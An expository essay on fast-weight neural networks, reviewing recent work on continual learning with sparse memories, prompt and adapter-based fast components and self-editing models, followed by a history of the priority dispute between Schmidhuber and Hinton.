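DeltaNets and test-time training layers normally lose their fast weights when a text ends. In the 2021 Wikipedia experiment, the DeltaNet that kept them predicted text slightly better. But lasting knowledge also has to survive later learning about other things, and few fast-weight experiments have measured whether it does.

### A large memory with few active slots

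A small matrix of fast weights soon overwrites what it has stored. A larger one would hold more but need more computation, because an ordinary network uses all its fast weights for every token. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) avoids this with a memory of 262,144 slots per layer, of which each token uses only eight. Each slot holds a vector of 512 numbers, so one layer has about 134 million fast weights, more than three times as many as all the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-27B combined.

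To find its eight slots, the layer splits the query in half and compares each half with a separate list of 512 half-keys. Each slot corresponds to one pair of half-keys, one from each list, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 slots. The layer takes the eight best matches from each list, scores their 64 combinations and keeps the best eight. This takes 1,024 comparisons instead of 262,144. As in attention, the layer returns an average of the eight slots, weighted by the softmax of their scores. If W has one column per slot and s lists the softmax weights, with zeros for unused slots, the result is W s.

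Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced this way of reading in 2019, for slots that stay fixed after training. Zhao and Jones made the slots change during use. After every 512 tokens, the layer takes a gradient step that brings what each token retrieved closer to the value vector of the token after it. For a single token, the step is

W ← W + g (v − W s) sᵀ

This is the delta rule with s as the key. The slow weights compute g, a gate between 0 and 1 that also sets how much of the retrieved vector enters the layer's output. When several tokens use the same slot, the layer averages their changes. Tokens that use different slots have orthogonal keys, so they do not interfere. A second update moves the half-keys so that the tokens spread over more slots. Without it, the share of slots in use over 32,000 tokens fell from 32% to 12% on one collection of long texts.

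Zhao and Jones added two or three of these layers to small language models with about 112 million other parameters. They trained the models on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve five numbers hidden in longer texts. In models without full attention, accuracy was often below 10% after one reading. It rose above 50% in many cases after a second reading and above 70% after further ones, and retrieval still worked with 128,000 tokens. Rereading may help because one step of the update rule removes only a fraction g Σ sᵢ² of the error, which is at most an eighth if the eight shares are equal.

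Models with unrestricted attention hardly used the memory, and their gates stayed near zero. Zhao and Jones therefore limited attention to the last 512 tokens during most of training. Three memory layers also slowed training from 54 sequences per second to 19. They added only about 3% more arithmetic, but the software for sparse updates is less mature, which caused the slowdown.

### Six domains in sequence

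Zhao and Jones then tested whether the memory retains what it learns about a subject. They chose six parts of the Pile, a large text collection: mathematics problems, court opinions, philosophy papers, biomedical articles, technical chat logs and patent backgrounds. From each, they took 4 million tokens for adaptation and a separate 4 million for testing. They ran the model on the six adaptation sets one after another, with its slow weights frozen. After each set, they measured its prediction error on all six test sets.

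The error on each domain fell after the model read that domain's text, but the gains often disappeared during later stages. Zhao and Jones concluded that newer domains had displaced the older knowledge. They plotted the changes without giving numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

This outcome is unsurprising because the memory, though very large for one document, is small for six domains of text. With eight slots per token, 4 million tokens use slots 32 million times, an average of about 120 times for each slot in the layer. The update rule also optimizes only for reproducing the current chunk and has no term that protects older content.

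The test passages differed from those the model had read, so a lower error reflects familiarity with a domain's vocabulary and style more than recall of particular facts. A fact in a rarely used slot could survive even if the general gain disappeared, or could be lost while the gain remained.

Sparse storage does not have to fail in this way. Zhao and Jones cite 2025 work in which Jessy Lin and colleagues used the same type of memory as slow weights, fine-tuned it, and greatly reduced forgetting. Zhao and Jones suggest adding a retention mechanism or gradually moving knowledge from faster memories to slower ones.

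### Separate settings for learning and forgetting

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, gave their memory separate controls for how strongly it learns and how much it forgets. The simplest version of their model, Falcon, uses the update

W ← (1 − ηλ) W + η (v − W k) kᵀ

η = β / (k · k + λ + ε)

where v is the current value, k is the key of the previous token, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The setting β, between 0 and 2, controls how much of the error a write corrects, and λ controls how much the whole memory shrinks. Dividing by the squared length of the key prevents the runaway errors that long keys cause in a plain DeltaNet. Under the key (2, 0), the value 1 now produces the weights (0.5, 0), which return exactly 1.

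The shrinking works like the decay in the palimpsest memories. With unit-length keys, β = 1 and λ = 0.01, less than 0.01% of what the memory held under unrelated keys is left after 1,000 writes. With λ = 0, stored values fade only when writes under similar keys overwrite them, as in Zhao and Jones's memory. Another version of Falcon corrects its errors on the last few key-value pairs together at every step. This is a form of rehearsal, but it covers a pair only while that pair is among the last few.

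In the title, "continual learning" means learning from one token to the next within a text, and the memory starts at zero. Zhang and colleagues report that Falcon was competitive in language modelling and better at adding numbers with more digits than those in training. These results support the update rule as a short-term memory, but they don't show whether knowledge survives a change of task.

### Prompts in place of fast weights

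*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes directly, but its fast component is a set of text prompts. The method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between improving these prompts and training the model's weights by reinforcement learning. Every six training steps, a second language model reads some of the model's attempts, with their errors, and proposes edits to the prompts. The method keeps several prompts that work well on different problems and uses them for the next six steps. One prompt for finding Wikipedia articles grew from a short instruction into a long list of advice, such as including exact page titles in the search.

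In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps on each of three tasks: checking factual claims, predicting the output of programs, and answering physics questions. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the second task at the end of the run.

| Training method | Predicting program output |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| The same, with 20% of examples from earlier tasks | 19.1 |
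| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 20.2 |
| The same, with prompts optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

All five methods ended with 44 to 46% on the first task, so the experiment found no difference in forgetting. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not learn the second task. When Tiwari and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, their method again did much better at predicting program output (37.1% against 23.8%), but ordinary reinforcement learning did better on the last task (49.0% against 45.6%).

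The prompts held a large part of what the system had learned. In a separate run on program output alone, the trained weights scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it. Weights trained only by reinforcement learning scored 38.1%. Tiwari and colleagues also tried to move the knowledge into the weights by training the model to respond without a prompt as it did with one. On the fact-checking task, this transferred some of the gain, but the result was still well below that of Fast-Slow Training.

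Calling these prompts fast weights is hard to justify, because editing a prompt doesn't change any connection strengths. Tiwari and colleagues themselves put "weights" in quotation marks when they introduce the idea. According to Dherin and colleagues, a prompt has the same effect on each token as some change of weights. That is true of any prompt, though, so calling these prompts fast weights for this reason would extend the term to all text that a model reads. Like Hinton and Plaut's network, however, the method has one part that adapts quickly and another that changes slowly.

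A prompt also retains information more reliably than fast weights do. A computer can save a prompt and restore it word for word years later, while associations stored in a shared matrix interfere with one another. However, the model has to process the prompt again each time, and a prompt can hold advice but not a large body of knowledge.

### Networks that write adapters

A generated adapter can also be saved and restored, and it does change the weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a trained matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

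W′ = W + B A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for W contains 65,536, because B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The product B A is the sum of eight outer products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so this adapter has the same form as eight writes through the per-unit interface of 1991.

Gradient descent usually trains a separate adapter for each task. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a hypernetwork to write an adapter in a single pass from a description of the task. Trained on nine existing adapters, it produced versions that performed as well as the originals on their test sets. The paper also reports that the hypernetwork can compress hundreds of adapters and write useful ones for tasks it has never seen.

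These adapters change how a model performs a task, but they store facts poorly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a document. One copy of the language model answers questions with the document in its input, and a second copy answers them with only the adapter. Gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork until the second copy's answers resemble the first's. Training changes only the hypernetwork's 309 million parameters and leaves the language model's roughly 2 billion frozen.

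The usual alternative, context distillation, trains a new adapter for every document by gradient descent on generated questions. The table compares the two on 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Scores are percentages of the model's score with the passage in its context.

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 |
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 |
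| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8 | 8.8 |

The last method requires the question in advance, so it is only an upper bound. Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% on the full test. It divides long documents into chunks, produces a rank-8 adapter for each, and joins them, so the combined adapter grows with the text, unlike a DeltaNet's matrix, which has a fixed size. In a simpler experiment, the hypernetwork was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet its adapters gave almost perfect recall of a number hidden in 40,000 tokens, although the language model's context window holds only 8,000.

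Each document has its own adapter and the original weights never change, so one document cannot overwrite another. But someone has to choose which adapter to load for each question. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the hypernetwork may have learned to treat every later question as being about the stored document. If so, a permanently loaded adapter could distort answers about other subjects.

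*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With a generated adapter and no document in its input, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The model was given the correct preceding words for each prediction, which made the task easier than answering a question about the document. *Internalizer* leaves tests on real tasks to later work.

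*vSFT* (2026) repeatedly updates an agent's weights with generated adapters in response to a supervisor's comments. Because the updates all change the same agent, a later correction may undo an earlier one, a problem that separate adapters avoid.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of facts that follow from the passage. Gradient descent then trains an adapter on this text, without a separate network for writing weights. In an outer loop, the model learns to write self-edits that are useful to train on. It writes five for a passage, and each is used to train a separate copy of the model. The copies answer questions without seeing the passage, and the original model trains on the self-edit whose copy did best.

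Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this, with 50 passages each, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's percent accuracy on SQuAD questions when it could not see the passage. For the last column, the model learned 200 passages together and then answered all 974 questions about them.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
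| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage barely helped, so the form of the text matters a lot. SEAL's lead over notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is small for single passages and clearer for 200 passages.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC collection, where each self-edit chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. After the outer loop, a model with 1 billion parameters solved the puzzle with 72.5% of its self-edits, compared with 20% before it. Without weight changes, the model solved none of the puzzles. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings.

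SEAL's accuracy was only 3.2 points lower when it learned 200 passages together than when it learned each one separately. Learning passages in sequence was more damaging. In another experiment, the model updated its weights after each passage in a stream, and Zweiger and colleagues retested it on all the earlier ones. Its performance on them declined gradually as the edits accumulated, but never collapsed completely. The outer loop had rewarded self-edits only for what they taught about the current passage, so it did not train the model to preserve older knowledge.

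The old facts may still have been in the weights despite the decline. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut recovered a network's old associations by retraining it on a few of them, and Zweiger and colleagues tested their model only without such retraining. Even so, knowledge that a model can use only after retraining is of limited value to someone asking it a question.

Zweiger and colleagues propose two remedies that they had not yet tried. The first lowers the reward when a self-edit harms earlier tasks, and the second allows only weight changes that preserve the outputs for old keys. In the small example of two overlapping keys, the memory (2, 0) returns 2 for the key (1, 0). Changing only the second weight to store 5 under (0.6, 0.8) gives (2, 4.75), which returns the correct answer for both keys. But each independent key protected this way removes one direction in which the weights can change, so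 after 1,000 such keys, the weights of a layer with 1,000 inputs can't change at all.

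## Who is credited with fast weights

Hinton and Schmidhuber have both worked on fast weights for decades, and their groups describe the history differently. They disagree partly about who was first, but the answer depends on whether the achievement is proposing connections that change quickly or training a network to control those changes. The published papers largely settle who was first to do each. Schmidhuber also claims an early form of the transformer, which is harder to judge because the claim combines a mathematical result with an argument about history.

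### Competing histories

In his December 2020 history of meta-learning, Schmidhuber wrote that von der Malsburg, in 1981, was "the first to explicitly emphasize" networks with rapidly changing connections. He found one ingredient, units that multiply their inputs, in networks that Ivakhnenko and Lapa published in 1965. He credited himself with the first system that learned, by end-to-end gradient descent, to change fast weights. In end-to-end training, errors in the final output adjust every trained part of the system.

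The 2026 update of Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2020) goes further, calling his March 1991 system "the first Transformer variant" and naming it the unnormalised linear Transformer, or ULTRA. This claim is apparently newer than the others. In December 2020 he named a version of the LSTM as the most famous network with fast weights, because its forget gates control the strength of each memory cell's connection to itself. He also dated his outer product updates to 1993. The paper on the equivalence with linear attention followed in 2021.

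The earlier date is correct, however, because the per-unit interface in Schmidhuber's 1991 conference paper already makes outer product updates.

In their introduction, Ba and colleagues trace fast weights to Hinton and Plaut, whose 1987 paper they credit with suggesting them for true recursion. They credit Schmidhuber's 1993 paper with pointing out that backpropagation could train such a system end to end, and correctly add that neither paper implemented recursion this way. They don't mention that Schmidhuber had trained working systems, though very small ones, two years earlier. They also leave out von der Malsburg, whom Hinton and Plaut had mentioned in 1987. Schmidhuber's conference paper cites von der Malsburg but not Hinton and Plaut.

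Irie and Gershman credit von der Malsburg, and then Hinton and Plaut, with networks that combine fast and slow weights. They say that none of this early work offered a way to learn how the synapses should change, and they date the first such method to Schmidhuber's papers of the early 1990s. Irie wrote the 2021 equivalence paper with Schmidhuber and Schlag, so he is not a neutral judge, but this division of credit fits what the papers contain.

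Even von der Malsburg had predecessors. In 1975, Little and Shaw suggested computing with short-term synaptic changes, and McCulloch and Pitts had discussed "alterable synapses" in 1943. Hinton's 1973 program is also older, but he never published it. "First to explicitly emphasize" is therefore more defensible than "introduced", the word used in the 2026 version of Schmidhuber's history.

### Möller and Thrun's equation

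The closest known predecessor of the 1991 system is Möller and Thrun's *Task Modularization by Network Modulation*, a workshop paper from November 1990, four months before Schmidhuber's technical report. Schmidhuber cited it and described his own equation for the fast weights as "essentially identical" to theirs. But the equation specifies only that a new fast weight depends on the old one and on a change, so two systems that share it can learn in quite different ways. For example, it also covers the decaying Hebbian rule that Ba and colleagues used in 2016, which shrinks the old weight and adds a change.

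In 1991, Schmidhuber claimed as new an exact gradient descent algorithm for this kind of architecture when inputs and outputs vary over time. In the 2026 version of *Deep Learning*, he makes the broader claim that no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to the fast weights of another network, or its own. The broader claim would be wrong if Möller and Thrun trained their modulating network with an approximate gradient, but the 1991 claim would still stand. In his short comparison, Schmidhuber does not specify which training method they used. Neither of his later histories names Möller and Thrun in its section on fast weights, so the original paper is the more careful source on this point.

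### Equivalence, rediscovery and influence

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* proved an equivalence between formulas in 2021, which would hold even if nobody who worked on transformers had ever heard of fast weights. The equivalence applies to linear attention, not to the softmax attention of the 2017 transformer. "First Transformer variant" is therefore true only if one counts linear transformers as transformers and overlooks differences in detail, such as the squashing of the fast weights. Schmidhuber correctly stresses that the computation his system needs grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas that of the 2017 design grows with its square, but ordinary recurrent networks have the same advantage.

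Mathematical equivalence between two methods is a poor guide to which came first, because the same algebra keeps reappearing. Katharopoulos and colleagues published the step from a list of stored patterns to a single matrix in 2020, but Irie and Gershman point out that Ba and colleagues had already published the reverse step, from the matrix to the list. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra back further, to work on the perceptron by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. A perceptron is an early one-layer network that learns by adding training inputs to its weights, or subtracting them, when it makes a mistake.

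Suppose a linear unit starts with zero weights and adds the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to them, so that its weights are (1.6, 0.8). Its response to a new input (1, 0) is 1.6. Taking the dot product of the new input with each stored input and adding the results, 1 and 0.6, gives the same number. The first calculation corresponds to fast weights and the second to attention without the softmax. If this equivalence were enough for credit, linear attention would be credited to work from 1964. The case for crediting the 1991 system is stronger because that system also trained a network to produce the patterns that the memory stores.

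Independent rediscovery is common, and Schmidhuber acknowledges two cases of his own. In 1987 he published what he believed was the first paper on genetic programming, a method of evolving computer programs, and later found that Nichael Cramer had published the idea in 1985. He also worked out a faster way to compute exact gradients in recurrent networks that Ronald Williams had already derived. In a more recent case, Hinton asked in print in 2022 whether fast weights could mimic a simplified transformer on sequential data. Irie and Gershman reply in a footnote that the 2021 paper had already shown that they can.

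Showing influence requires a different kind of evidence, such as a citation. The 2017 transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, cites the LSTM paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber and the layer normalisation paper by Ba, Kiros and Hinton. It cites none of the fast weight papers from 1981 to 1993, nor the one from 2016. On attention, it cites recent work on translation and reading text. An author may know a paper without citing it, but the reference list does not support the idea that the transformer grew out of fast weights.

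The influence of Schmidhuber's work is easy to document elsewhere. Ba and colleagues cited his 1993 paper, and Ha and colleagues credited him in *HyperNetworks*. His group also published the DeltaNet, from which the fast weight layers in the Qwen and Kimi models descend. Irie and Gershman attribute the revival of fast weight programmers mainly to their connection with the transformer.

On 18 June 2026, Schmidhuber repeated his case in *Munich 1991*, with a preface by David Ha, first author of *HyperNetworks*. Ha wrote that Schmidhuber's team had published "the very first Transformer variant" in 1991. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter response that akmaier wrote with some help from AI, accepts that the mechanism of linear attention was present in the early 1990s. It credits the 2017 paper with a combination that worked on real text, including several attention heads per layer, information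 about word positions, normalisation, a training recipe and matrix shapes that suited the hardware. That division of credit seems fair, although the equivalence still does not cover the softmax.

### Replies to Schmidhuber and the Nobel Prize

Hinton has said little in public about who invented fast weights, and his clearest remark is ambiguous. In the interview with Mitchell, recorded after the 2024 Nobel Prize, he called his 1973 program the first thing he did with fast weights, then added, "I should say fast weights were invented by Schmidhuber in nineteen ninety, something." Taken literally, this contradicts both his previous sentence and his 1987 paper. He may have been joking, and a transcript does not convey tone, so the remark is weak evidence that he concedes priority to Schmidhuber.

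Hinton was more direct about backpropagation, over which Schmidhuber has criticised him for years. He told Mitchell that several groups had invented it, and that he and his colleagues had shown it really worked for learning representations. The two had argued about this earlier, after Hinton received the Honda Prize. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation* reports Schmidhuber's complaint that the field often overlooks original creators such as Paul Werbos.

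Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has objected to Schmidhuber's general view of credit. He told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber believes whoever has "the germ of an idea" should get the credit for everything that comes after. Schmidhuber answered that science settles such disputes by facts, such as the dates of publications and patents, and that Einstein did not build GPS. Dates can settle who published an equation first, but LeCun was disputing how much of a later system came from that equation.

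According to akmaier, Schmidhuber's rule is that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. This works well when both worked on the same method. It does not settle the dispute over the transformer, because the two sides disagree about how similar the 1991 and 2017 methods are.

The Nobel Prize in Physics for Hopfield and Hinton renewed these arguments in October 2024, but mostly about inventions other than fast weights. Fortune (2024) reported criticism from Schmidhuber and others that the award overlooked Werbos and Shun-Ichi Amari. In March 2025, Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a public discussion. He accused the laureates of republishing methods by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing them. Stephen Grossberg wrote that the two had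 won for models they did not discover, and listed several authors who had developed backpropagation before Hinton, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*.

An earlier publication date is enough to establish priority, but a charge of plagiarism also requires evidence that the later author knew of the earlier work and concealed it. Some researchers now add earlier authors' names to a model's name instead of making that charge. Irie and Gershman, for example, use the name "Amari-Little-Hopfield networks", after papers from 1972, 1974 and 1982.

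### The quiet years from 1993 to 2016

Ba and colleagues wrote in 2016 that until recently there had been "surprisingly little practical investigation" of additional forms of memory in recurrent networks. Some work on fast weights had continued. In 2005, Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber used them in reinforcement learning, with networks small enough that one could directly output every weight of another. Still, the 1991 method had no prominent successor for more than twenty years, and some of the proposed explanations have better evidence than others.

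Memory was an obstacle to training. Irie and Gershman note that ordinary backpropagation needs copies of the fast weight matrix, which can easily exceed a graphics processor's memory. With the batches of 128 sequences that Ba and colleagues used, storing a 100-by-100 matrix at each of 1,000 steps would require 1.28 billion numbers, or about 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ba and colleagues called having to give up such batches a "huge penalty", and avoided it by storing past hidden states instead of the matrix.

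The size of the obstacle can be calculated, but whether it kept researchers away is conjecture. Both known remedies, storing the states and undoing each addition during the backward pass, need only algebra available in 1993, so a group with enough interest could have found them.

Computers were also slow. Schmidhuber says that computation cost a million times more in 1991 than in 2022, and that computers in 2005 were about a thousand times faster than in the early 1990s. This helps explain why the first experiments had only three fast weights, too few to show any advantage in storage. It does not explain why other recurrent networks, such as the LSTM that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, did better in the same period.

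The success of the LSTM is probably a better explanation, although nobody seems to have tested it. The LSTM could also carry information over long delays, without needing a separate matrix for each sequence. Schmidhuber himself calls language processing a traditional LSTM domain. On the 2016 retrieval task, an LSTM with 100 units made no errors, so anyone with a working LSTM had little reason to try fast weights unless their task involved many more associations. Interest returned after researchers had seen from attention how useful it was to look up individual past states, and grew once the amount of computation attention needs on long texts became a problem.

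Mitchell recalls that neural networks in general were also out of favour in machine learning during the 1990s and early 2000s. That reduced the number of people who might have continued the work, but the disfavour affected every kind of network and had ended some years before 2016.

Later readers may have missed the older papers because the terminology kept changing. Von der Malsburg wrote of synaptic modulation and Feldman of dynamic connections. In 1991 alone, Schmidhuber used "dynamic links" in the title of his conference paper and "fast-weight memories" in the title of his technical report. Later terms include fast weight controllers, hypernetworks and linear transformers, and a search for any one of these terms would miss most of the papers that use the others.

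Irie and Gershman say that modern researchers "rebranded" the idea of one network generating another's weights as hypernetworks. But that term dates from 2016, when the quiet period was ending, and the paper that introduced it credited Schmidhuber. Renaming therefore explains gaps in recent citations better than it explains the lack of work before 2016. Related designs have also been renamed. Irie and Gershman point out that the central recurrence in Mamba is the LSTM's memory cell update with simpler gates. Researchers had already published similar models as Quasi RNNs in 2017 and Simple Recurrent Units in 2018.
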